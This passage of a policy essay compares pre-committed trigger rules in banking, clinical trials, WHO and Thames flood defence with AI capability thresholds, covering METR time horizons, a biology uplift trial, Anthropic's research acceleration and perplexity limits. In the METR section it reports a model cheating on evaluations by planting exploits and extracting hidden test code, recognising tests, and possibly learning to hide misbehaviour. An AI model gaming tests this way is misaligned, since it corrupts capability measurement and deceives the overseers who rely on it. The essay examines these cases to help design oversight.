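In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI developers, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter asking for "a right to warn about advanced artificial intelligence". They wanted companies to stop using contracts to prevent criticism, to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to let staff go public if that failed. They said existing whistleblower law mostly protects people who report crimes, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet illegal. OpenAI had already begun releasing former employees from non-disparagement agreements in May, after the press revealed them, so the letter did not cause that change, although it added to the pressure for a law.

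California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, prohibits developers of the most advanced AI models from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. Employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or someone inside the company with power to investigate. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel. They must give the person who reported a concern monthly updates on the investigation, and share the reports and their responses with directors and officers at least once a quarter.

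On paper, this fixes the fault that kept the O-ring argument from Aldrich, because the managers in between no longer decide whether to inform senior people. But a quarter is a long time when a company may decide on a release within weeks. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so a product engineer who finds a problem may have to rely on older laws. The law also requires the company to investigate and report back, but not to stop anything in the meantime.

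The law took effect in January 2026, and the attorney general's first annual summary of employee reports is due by 1 January 2027. The summary will give anonymous totals, which can show whether people use the law. To learn whether an employee's report delayed a release or changed a safeguard, someone would have to compare what the company planned before the report with what it did afterwards.

Employees went public again in July 2026 with an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". An open letter can reach a wide audience, but nobody has to answer it, and its influence is hard to separate from other causes. For example, OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra the following month but attributed the pause to its own assessment of the model's hacking ability, so the timing alone doesn't show that the letter had any effect.

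## Records of trigger rules in banking, medicine, public health and flood defence

A dissent channel can make senior people answer a warning but can't make them act on it. American bank regulators, the researchers who run clinical trials, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the agency that protects London from flooding have all tied some of their actions to measurements or conditions they chose in advance. Most of these rules are old enough for outsiders to have checked how they performed.

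### Banking: a precise signal that arrives late

In the 1980s, American regulators let hundreds of insolvent savings and loan associations, which lent mainly to home buyers, stay open. Closing one meant admitting a loss and facing angry owners and politicians. The owners had little of their own money left to lose, so many gambled on riskier loans. The cleanup cost taxpayers about $124 billion.

Congress responded in 1991 by taking away part of the regulators' discretion. According to CLMR's *Government Accountability Office Reports On Prompt Corrective Action Framework*, a summary by an Australian law research center, the new system required regulators to identify and promptly address shortages of capital, to minimize losses to the fund that insures bank deposits. A bank's capital is roughly what its owners would have left if it sold its assets at their recorded value and paid its debts.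 The law sorts banks into five categories by several capital ratios. The simplest ratio divides capital by total assets:

| Category | Capital as a share of assets (original rules) | Required steps |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalized | 4% to 5% | The bank needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Below 4% | The bank submits a plan to restore its capital, limits its growth and seeks approval for acquisitions and new branches |
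| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 3% | The regulator also imposes stronger measures, such as making the bank sell shares or replace its managers |
| Critically undercapitalized | 2% or less (on a stricter definition of capital) | The regulator takes control of the bank within 90 days, unless it documents why another course would be better |

Regulators kept more freedom to be strict than to be lenient. If they think a bank is unsafe, they can treat it as though it were one category lower, but they can't use this power to move it into the bottom category. Similarly, the judge in the earlier worked example can add an action but not cancel one. If a bank's failure causes a large enough loss to the insurance fund, the regulator's inspector general must investigate how the regulator supervised the bank, which gives officials a reason not to wait.

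The 2008 financial crisis was the rule's first severe test. The insurance fund's balance fell from about $52 billion at the end of 2007 to about minus $21 billion two years later. In 2011, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the rule had not prevented widespread losses. Every bank that fell below the capital thresholds and then failed during the crisis cost the fund money. As a share of the banks' assets, these losses were about as large as those from failed banks that had never triggered the rule. This comparison offers little sign that the rule reduced losses, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

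The GAO blamed the use of the capital ratio as the signal. Bad loans, weak earnings and poor management usually appear before capital falls, because a bank reduces its recorded capital only when it recognizes a loss. Suppose a bank has $100 million in assets and $93 million in debts, but its loans are worth $8 million less than its accounts show. It is insolvent by $1 million. If it has recognized only $1 million of the loss, it reports capital of $6 million on assets of $99 million, or about 6 percent, and is still in the top category. The bank may be beyond rescue by the time the ratio falls below 4 percent.

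Regulators' discretion did no better. Most of the banks that failed had already been on a regulator's watch list, typically for more than a year. Regulators had the power to act, but the GAO found that they used it inconsistently. It also found that measures of loan quality and liquidity helped predict failure, and recommended that regulators consider adding a trigger that didn't depend on capital.

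The weakness remained in 2023. Silicon Valley Bank entered that year in the top capital category despite large losses on its bonds, which accounting rules let it leave out of its capital ratios. Depositors withdrew $42 billion on 9 March, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

Still, regulators told the GAO that the rule made closures more orderly and encouraged banks to hold more capital. The effect on capital would be easy to miss in a study of failed banks, because a bank that raised its capital in time to avoid the restrictions might never have failed. The rule also legally required regulators to close the weakest banks, a duty their predecessors in the 1980s did not have.

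### Medicine: the danger of looking too often

Researchers running a clinical trial check the results as they come in. If a drug is clearly saving lives, it would be wrong to keep giving half the patients a placebo. But each check is another chance to mistake luck for a benefit.

By convention, researchers call a result significant if a useless drug would produce a difference at least that large less than 5 percent of the time. The false-alarm rate is therefore 5 percent if they check the data once. If they check five times, at equal intervals, and stop at the first significant result, the rate rises to about 14 percent. This is lower than the 23 percent (1 − 0.95⁵) that five independent checks would give, because each check includes all the patients from the previous ones and so the results tend to agree.

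Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a correction in 1979. It uses z, the difference between the groups divided by its standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary by chance. A single test at the 5 percent level requires z to be above 1.96 in either direction. With five looks, the O'Brien-Fleming boundary at look k is:

2.04 × √(5/k)

The boundary is 4.56 at the first look and falls to 2.04 at the last. In effect, evidence accumulates as patients' results come in, and the total must reach the same level at every look, which only a very large difference can do early on.

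| Look | Chance of a false alarm by this look, testing at 5% each time | Level required by O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 10.7% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 12.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 4.1% |

The corrected rule raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time over all five looks. The required level at the last look is only slightly stricter, at 4.1 percent instead of 5.

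The same arithmetic applies when AI developers test a model repeatedly, and retesting can also produce false reassurance. In the worked example, the test missed 20 percent of dangerous models. If a developer ran three independent tests and counted a single pass as clearance, it would miss 49 percent of them (1 − 0.8³).

Crossing the boundary does not normally stop a trial automatically. An independent data monitoring board, which sees the results while the researchers don't, recommends whether to continue. The board also considers side effects, the quality of the data and new results from other trials. In the Women's Health Initiative, a trial of hormone therapy in 16,608 American women, the board saw early signs of increased heart attacks and strokes in 2000 and 2001. It had the participants informed but let the trial continue because the balance of harm and benefit was still uncertain.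 In 2002, the breast cancer results crossed their boundary and a combined index also indicated net harm, so the board recommended stopping the trial about three years early.

That trial's designers had required weaker evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. A boundary like O'Brien and Fleming's prevents false alarms by making people wait, so an AI developer shouldn't demand near certainty at the first test if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm.

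Trials that stop early for benefit tend to exaggerate that benefit, even when they follow a good stopping rule. Bassler, Briel and Montori (2010), in *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, compared 91 such trials with 424 trials on the same questions that did not stop early. On average, the relative risk (the rate of bad outcomes with treatment divided by the rate without it) was 0.71 times as high in the trials that stopped early. If completed trials showed that a drug cut deaths by 20 percent, a typical trial that stopped early would have suggested a cut of about 43 percent (1 − 0.8 × 0.71). For 39 of the 63 questions, the completed trials together showed no significant benefit.

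The exaggeration was about the same with or without a formal stopping rule, and was largest in trials where fewer than 500 patients had the outcome under study. A stopping rule limits how often a useless drug appears to work, but trials still tend to reach the threshold for stopping when chance has inflated the result.

Other statisticians objected to the comparison. Removing the trials that stopped early because of high results tends to leave trials with low results, so the gap between the two groups overstates the error. Bassler, Montori and colleagues (2013) reviewed the controversy in *Reflections on meta-analyses involving trials stopped early for benefit*. They maintained that theory, simulations and data all show that trials stopped early overestimate benefit on average, possibly by a lot when events are few. Both sides accept that a result that triggers a stop is likely to be somewhat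 too high. An AI developer whose model has crossed a threshold could therefore pause at once, then repeat the test with new questions before deciding how long the pause should last.

### Public health: one rule that ignored severity, and one decision that came late

WHO has used both pre-committed triggers and case-by-case judgment. Under its influenza guidance of April 2009, a virus reached phase 5 when it caused sustained outbreaks in communities in at least two countries in one WHO region. It reached phase 6, a pandemic, when it also caused such outbreaks in at least one country in another region. The phases were based on how far a virus had spread, regardless of how ill it made people. Governments had built their own plans around the phases, and some had vaccine purchase contracts that took effect at phase 6.

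A new H1N1 virus, "swine flu", tested the rule that same month. WHO used separate legal powers to declare an international emergency on 25 April, according to its *H1N1 IHR Emergency Committee*. It moved to phase 5 on 29 April and to phase 6 on 11 June. Between those two moves, Britain, Japan and other governments asked it to consider severity before declaring a pandemic, so there was some bargaining over whether to apply the rule even though it was based on spread.

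By June, WHO considered the pandemic moderate, but the declaration still activated plans that governments had written for much deadlier viruses. France ordered 94 million doses of vaccine and vaccinated fewer than six million people. The phase rule didn't account for how deadly a virus was. In a hypothetical pandemic that infects 12 million people, a virus that kills 1 in 5,000 of them would cause 2,400 deaths and one that kills 1 in 50 would cause 240,000, but both would be in phase 6.

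Critics suspected that WHO had changed the rules to allow the declaration. IP-Watch's *Committee examines undue influence, coordination in WHO avian flu response* (2010) reports that WHO was accused of removing references to severity in the April guidelines and denied it. WHO had deleted a phrase about "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" from a web page on pandemics. An institution that rewrites a trigger, or even its description, just before using it will struggle to show that it acted in good faith.

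Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine, led the official review, WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011). His committee found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the decisions, but it criticized the complicated phases, the lack of a consistent measure of severity and WHO's secrecy about who was advising it. Member states supported its 15 recommendations, according to WHO's *Role of the IHR in the H1N1 Outbreak and Response*. In 2013, WHO reduced the phases to four and separated them from national action, which made them closer to signposts than triggers. Each government would now assess its own risk before choosing a response.

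The World Health Organization's (WHO) response to Ebola depended on discretion. The International Health Regulations, a treaty, require a country to notify WHO of an event that meets at least two of four conditions, such as being unusual or likely to spread abroad. The Director-General, advised by a committee, then decides whether the event is an international emergency, and no number of cases or affected countries requires a declaration.

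Guinea confirmed an Ebola outbreak in March 2014. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières said on 21 June that the epidemic was out of control. WHO declared an emergency on 8 August, when officials had counted about 1,700 cases and more than 900 deaths. More than 11,000 people eventually died. According to internal documents that the Associated Press obtained, senior WHO officials had discussed a declaration in June but worried about angering the affected countries and hurting their economies. An independent panel under Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam, concluded in 2015 that the delay was significant and unjustifiable. The outbreak had been reported to WHO as required, but the decision to declare an emergency was left to judgment, and the delay occurred there.

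A simple trigger might have led WHO to declare an emergency sooner. If it had committed to doing so once Ebola was spreading in two neighboring countries, it would have had to act by early June 2014 at the latest, when the disease was spreading in both Guinea and Sierra Leone. The same rule would have required a declaration for an outbreak in Gabon and the Republic of Congo in 2001 and 2002, which ended after fewer than 130 cases. One false alarm in more than a decade seems acceptable in exchange for two extra months in 2014, though it is easy to write such a rule after seeing which outbreak grew out of control. No one can know how many lives an earlier declaration would have saved, because a declaration does not itself supply doctors or beds.

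Influenza spreads far more easily than Ebola, and WHO had just been through two years of criticism for overreacting, which may have made its officials more hesitant in 2014. These differences make it hard to tell from the two cases whether triggers cause overreaction and discretion causes dismissal.

Stocking's panel recommended an intermediate alert so that WHO could warn countries without declaring a full emergency. The lack of one mattered again in January 2020, when the committee on the new coronavirus split and the declaration came a week later. Member states amended the regulations in 2024, with effect from September 2025 for countries that had not rejected the changes. The amendments added a higher level, a "pandemic emergency", which depends on spread and on whether the disease is overwhelming health systems and disrupting society, or is at high risk of doing so. That answers part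 of the complaint from 2009, but they did not include the intermediate alert the panel wanted after Ebola.

### Flood defence: fixing the date of a decision

London's flood managers have tried not to commit too early to either an action or a threshold. The Thames Barrier, a set of movable gates across the river, protects the city from storm tides. Sea level is rising, but nobody knows how fast it will do so later this century. The Environment Agency's *TE2100 Plan* (2012) considered building one very large set of defences immediately and rejected the idea as expensive and damaging to the environment. The defences could also become a "white elephant" if the sea rose more slowly than predicted. Waiting for clear proof of danger would also fail, because some works take at least 20 years to prepare.

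The agency worked backwards to find the date by which someone must decide. It estimated when the existing defences would stop being adequate and subtracted the time needed to plan and build their replacement. In 2012, it expected to need a new arrangement by 2070, at a cost of £6 billion to £7 billion, and set the decision for 2050. It named two leading options, upgrading the existing defences or building a new barrier downstream, but left the choice to whoever would be in charge in 2050. Meanwhile, it would protect the land that the options might need.

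The dates can change in response to ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the defences, development on the flood plain and public attitudes to risk. The Environment Agency called them "triggers for change", although most of them work as signposts. A sharp change in one requires a review, which may bring work forward, delay it or switch to another option. According to the agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the required heights of the defences stay the same and only the deadlines change.

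One indicator does have a numerical limit. The agency wants the barrier to close no more than 50 times a year on average, because frequent closures leave too little time for maintenance. Raising the river walls upstream allows the barrier to stay open on more high tides. But the annual count of closures is a poor warning. It reached 50 in the year from mid-2013 to mid-2014, and only two other years from the barrier's opening to mid-2020 had more than 10. A rule set to fire at 50 closures in any single year would have fired in 2014, mostly because of a stormy winter. The agency found no statistically significant upward trend, so a rule that waited for a clear trend would not have fired for decades.

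The agency therefore relies on projections. It used the expected height of ordinary spring tides to predict when the average number of closures would reach 50. Brand and Haigh's *Thames Estuary 2100* describes a tool that estimates the number of closures by simulating many possible futures. The tide gauges were more informative than the closures. At Southend, near the river's mouth, the sea rose by about 1.4 millimeters a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 millimeters a year after 1990.

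The first full review moved the deadline for raising the upstream walls from 2065 to 2050, and the deadline for choosing the barrier's replacement from 2050 to 2040, according to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. The replacement was still due in 2070, so the time allowed for planning and building it grew from 20 years to 30. The review also found that the options now differed less in their costs and benefits, and kept all of them open. If the agency had committed in 2012 to one of its two favorites, it might have given up a better choice.

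The Environment Agency published a 15-year monitoring review in August 2026, according to its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023). Later that month, РИА Новости's *Новую плотину через Темзу придется построить на 20 лет раньше, пишут СМИ* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that London would need a new barrier 20 years early. 72news.ru's *Лондон решил досрочно возвести новую дамбу от наводнений*, another account of the same report, gives the likely replacement date as between 2050 and 2060. It cites unnamed officials as saying that heavy use had worn the barrier and hindered repairs, and it says that closures are expected to reach 50 a year by 2035.

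If that is right, the agency's method has a serious problem, because a plan that moves its dates as evidence arrives works only if the evidence arrives before the new date for deciding. Subtracting 30 years from 2050 gives a decision date of 2020, so the time to decide may already have passed. Starting from 2060 gives 2030. The closures would also reach their limit 15 years before the deadline for raising the upstream walls.

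The plan may also have encouraged the kind of building Kydland and Prescott warned about in their flood-plain example. Between 2009 and the 2021 review, the number of homes in the plan's area grew by 17 percent and their value rose from £200 billion to £321 billion. London's growth has many causes, but a public plan to defend the area for a century gives people little reason to build elsewhere.

### How AI compares

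| Case | Quality of the signal | Lead time | Who can override | Observed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank capital rule | Precise, but late and partly under the bank's control | Often too short to save the bank | Regulators can be stricter on judgment, and more lenient only within limits | Dismissal: costly failures in 2008 despite the rule |
| Trial stopping rules | Good, with a known rate of false alarms | Usually months between looks | An independent board can recommend continuing or stopping | Overstated benefits in trials that stop early |
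| WHO influenza phases, 2009 | Good on spread, silent on severity | Weeks | The Director-General judges whether the virus meets the criteria | Overreaction: more vaccine than some countries could use |
| WHO Ebola declaration, 2014 | Case reports with no threshold | Months | The whole decision is discretionary | Dismissal: over four months from confirmation to declaration |
| Thames Estuary 2100 | Good long-term tide records, noisy closure counts | 20 to 30 years | Reviews can move dates or change options | Deadlines set at least 10 to 15 years too late |

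The banking case is the closest to company-run AI testing. A developer, like a bank, produces much of the evidence about itself and has reasons to be slow to acknowledge bad news. But bank examiners can check a bank's accounts against common rules, and regulators have thousands of past failures to learn from. AI has no comparable record, and what a capability score measures is less clear than what a capital ratio measures. Banking supervisors had trouble even with those advantages, so an AI trigger that depends on a single score is risky. The GAO's remedy, a second trigger based on a different kind of evidence, would be easy to copy.

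AI developers could also copy the monitoring board, whose members see the results before the people with a stake in them do. Developers can't copy the known false-alarm rate, because it depends on randomly assigning patients to a treatment that stays the same throughout the trial, whereas a model in training changes between tests.

The 2009 phases have a direct counterpart in AI. The harm from a model depends not only on what it can do but also on who can use it and how well others can defend themselves, much as the harm from a virus depends on severity as well as spread. A threshold that ignores access and defences could impose the same restrictions on a model kept inside a laboratory and on one that anyone can download. With AI, as with Ebola, things can get much worse while officials deliberate. But WHO could count cases that several governments reported, and it had no product to sell.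 A developer deciding whether to declare its own model dangerous has a stronger motive to wait than WHO did.

Of these cases, the Thames is the least like AI capability. Measuring tides doesn't change them, and a century of records shows which way they are moving. The agency could misjudge a deadline by 15 years and still have time to correct it, while a developer may have only months between one model and the next. Subtracting the time needed to prepare from the time left still works on that scale. If a developer expects a dangerous ability in 18 months and adequate security takes 12 months to build, it has six months to decide. If the ability might arrive in 10 months, the developer is already late and should start building before any test has shown the danger.

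## Measurement studies: whether AI capability tests can carry a trigger

A developer that starts building security early still needs a way to tell when a model has reached the dangerous level. The developer's tests are only a few years old, and a model's result can depend on how the testers score it.

### Applying a 40-hour trigger to GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's time horizon is one of the best-known measures of AI ability. METR gives a model software tasks of different lengths, measured by how long each takes a skilled person, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to task length. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent time horizon as the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. A model with a ten-hour horizon would succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person ten hours, however quickly the model itself works.

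In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model kept cheating. On one task, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run on the same software. It normally counts such attempts as failures, but here it also calculated the horizon with them discarded and with them counted as successes.

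Suppose a developer had promised to stop work on any model with a horizon above 40 hours, about one working week:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval | Does the trigger fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes |

The model and its attempts are the same in every row, so the scoring choice alone determines whether the developer has to stop. Suppose, for example, that a model makes ten attempts at 40-hour tasks, and four succeed honestly, three fail and three involve cheating. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 57 percent (4/7) if the testers discard those attempts, and 70 percent if cheating counts as success. Only the first figure puts the horizon below 40 hours.

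How to score an attempt in which the model cheated depends on the danger the trigger is meant to detect. If the developer is worried that a model could do a week of research unaided, the attempt is weak evidence either way, because the model might have solved the task honestly if cheating had been impossible. If the worry is hacking, breaking into the hidden files is evidence of the ability. A developer should choose the scoring method when it writes the rule, because once the results are in, everyone will know which method lets the work continue.

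METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left it with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why that interval is so wide. The 40-hour threshold was also outside the range the test could measure well, since METR regarded measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the tasks it then had. In its January description of those tasks, METR (2026) reported that only 31 of the 228 took people eight hours or more, and that it had measured human times for only five of those and estimated the rest.

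A developer can still act on such poor evidence if it has decided how to treat uncertainty. Suppose a model is dangerous exactly when its horizon exceeds 40 hours, and the developer acts at a 10 percent probability of danger, as in the earlier worked example. If we loosely read the intervals as probabilities, the chance that the horizon exceeds 40 hours is about 2.5 percent when cheating counts as failure and at least 50 percent when the cheating attempts are discarded. A developer unsure which treatment is right should stop if it gives discarding at least a 16 percent chance of being right (0.16 × 50% + 0.84 × 2.5% ≈ 10%). A rule based only on METR's standard estimate would let the work continue.

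METR resorted to judgment in concluding that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other test scores and the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That seems reasonable, but OpenAI had supplied those scores and had to approve METR's post. METR said that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions, but that the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

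Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, and METR saw Sol reasoning about its test environment. METR took some comfort from how openly Sol misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to hide its misbehavior. A trigger based on the number of detected incidents could therefore stop firing as the danger grew.

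### Longer tasks and real work

METR has since extended its tests. Its November update is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This would put Astra so close to the imagined 40-hour trigger that even a small measurement error could change whether the trigger is met.

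Sol's scores of 11.3 and 270 hours are about 4.6 doublings apart, or more than 16 months at that doubling time. The choice of how to count cheating could therefore bring the trigger forward or delay it by over a year.

The update also included work that is hard to score automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI tests, and that its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

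Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He points to data from inside OpenAI and Google, where models manage much shorter tasks than the benchmarks suggest. Kelly Hong (2026) reached a similar result in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a study at Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. She tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

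A developer that stopped work because of a high horizon might therefore be overreacting if the danger it feared required good judgment over weeks of messy work. This argument applies less to hacking, because an attacker can usually tell at once whether an exploit works, which makes hacking similar to the checkable tasks on which models do best.

### The grey zone in biology

For biological weapons, the best test is an experiment with human participants, and even a good experiment can be inconclusive. Anthropic turned on stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk from a new model was low, not because it had shown that the risk was high. A trigger has to specify whether it fires when the developer can't show low risk or only when there is proof of high risk. The first rule will cause more overreaction, and the second will cause more dismissal.

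A randomized trial the following summer used safe laboratory tasks, one of the substitutes Karnofsky had listed. Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them tasks that together model how a scientist builds a virus from its genetic material. One group could use AI models, and the other had only the internet. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know who was in which group.

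| Result | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the workflow | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, although the one for growing cells came close (p = 0.059). The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95 percent interval, 0.74 to 2.62). Participants with AI also seemed to get further through the intermediate steps.

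The trial gives no evidence of a large effect on the whole workflow, but it can't rule one out, because so few people finished. Four of 77 people finished with AI (5.2 percent), and five of 76 without it (6.6 percent). A standard calculation from these counts gives a 95 percent interval for the effect of AI from a fall of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 7. A 7-point rise would mean that AI had doubled the completion rate. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 percent, the trial would have needed about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as it had.

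The result doesn't show whether Karnofsky's threshold has been met either. The interval for the group with AI runs from about 2 to 13 percent, which includes his threshold of 10 percent. Making and releasing a real weapon would be harder than these tasks, which suggests that the true chance is lower. But Karnofsky allowed his amateur six months, while the trial ran only from June to August, so the trial may have understated what a determined person could do.

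The trial tested models from mid-2025, and developers had released stronger ones by the time the results came out. Because such trials take months, a trigger that depended on one would usually be based on results for an older model. These trials are more useful for checking whether an existing safeguard is still worth keeping. The modest results are some evidence that mid-2025 models were less dangerous than their test scores suggested, but hardly enough to justify removing the safeguards from newer models.

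### Anthropic's research speed and its twofold mark

Another signal is how much AI speeds up AI development. Faster development gives developers less time to prepare safeguards, and dangerous abilities could appear between tests. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains the company's if-then commitments, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research, which the company has set at about twice the earlier pace of progress.

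METR examined this from inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, and published its assessment on 5 November. Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing, and about 15 interviews with staff. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a newsletter post that quotes the assessment at length, reports METR's main conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

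The clearest public evidence came from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, with wide uncertainty.

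Whether this crosses the twofold mark depends partly on whether the mark counts all of the acceleration or only the part caused by AI. A 1.9-fold pace is 90 percent faster than before. If AI caused 80 percent of that increase, AI alone made progress 72 percent faster, or about 1.7 times the old pace. Measurement error could put the total on either side of 2, while AI's contribution looks more clearly below it. Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless read the assessment and Anthropic's policy as showing that the threshold had already been crossed.

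The ratio also depends on the period used for comparison. Suppose the index used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 28.5, a ratio of 1.9. If the earlier period was unusually slow and the normal rate was 18 points, the ratio is only about 1.6. METR acknowledged that the earlier rate might have been unusually low and that the index concentrates on tasks that are easy to check. METR also thought it might have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates had recently increased further.

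Staff opinion was less useful. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that employees using the best internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its case.

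METR's figure for the acceleration was higher than those in Anthropic's published documents, which had put it at no less than 1.5 and later at 1.7, because METR included models that the public had not seen. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. A government that relied only on released models could learn too late that a threshold was near.

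But outsiders can't check METR's work either. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to verify. He promised a separate report on where the company stood against its policy. The signal could therefore support a trigger only if someone with METR's level of access could also declare the threshold met. As of November, only Anthropic could do so, though METR could publish its opinion.

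### Pretraining loss as a shared limit

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a signal that is much simpler to calculate. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its loss is a measure of how badly it predicts:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

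The sum covers all N tokens in a test text, and a lower loss means better predictions. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss is also called log-perplexity. A loss of 0.91 gives a perplexity of about 2.5, which means the model's average uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among two or three equally likely tokens.

Pachocki published loss figures for OpenAI's models in his essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on test data from OpenAI's internal code. Pachocki wrote that models with a loss below 0.8 had shown transformative abilities in hacking and mathematics, and that a model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems. He expected more such abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but did not know what they would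 be.

He therefore proposed common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behavior. Developers could lift the limits once they reached a milestone, which might be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He thought this was urgent because AI could drive fundamental advances in training methods as early as 2027.

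Qubit's *Az OpenAI közös felső határt szabna a mesterséges intelligencia fejlettségének* explains why he preferred perplexity to ordinary tests. Companies can inflate a model's test score by training it on similar material, but he argued that perplexity is hard to make look better than it is. This argument is weaker when perplexity is used to limit models than when it is used to rank them, because developers under a limit would want their models to look worse. They could do that by choosing unfamiliar test text or by moving some of the training to a later stage.

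Pachocki himself listed four drawbacks, according to Mint's *Explained*:

- Developers use different test texts and training data, so their figures are hard to compare.
- Perplexity doesn't correspond to any particular task that people care about.
- It misses advances made after pretraining, such as teaching a model to reason step by step.
- Nobody knows the lowest loss that is possible, because some text is unpredictable.

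The last of these makes it hard to choose a number. If the lowest possible loss is 0.60, a model that improves from 0.76 to 0.68 has removed half of its avoidable error. If the lowest possible loss is 0.40, the same improvement removes only 22 percent. The trigger's limit is equally far away in both cases, but Pachocki expects small gains near the lowest possible loss to bring larger leaps in ability.

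Comparisons between companies may be easier to fix. Microsoft soon reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, using OpenAI's test text and the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman suggested that companies with different tokenizers report bits per byte instead. If one tokenizer's tokens average four bytes and another's average five, losses of 0.8 and 1.0 nats per token both equal 0.2 nats per byte, or about 0.29 bits per byte. The two models predict the text equally well, even though one has a higher loss per token. Companies would still have to agree on a test text that none of them had trained on.

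OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the proposal on 30 November, asking AI developers to agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman argued that shared rules were needed to keep cautious companies from falling behind, which is the problem in Gan's game between rivals.

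### Kaplan's reply

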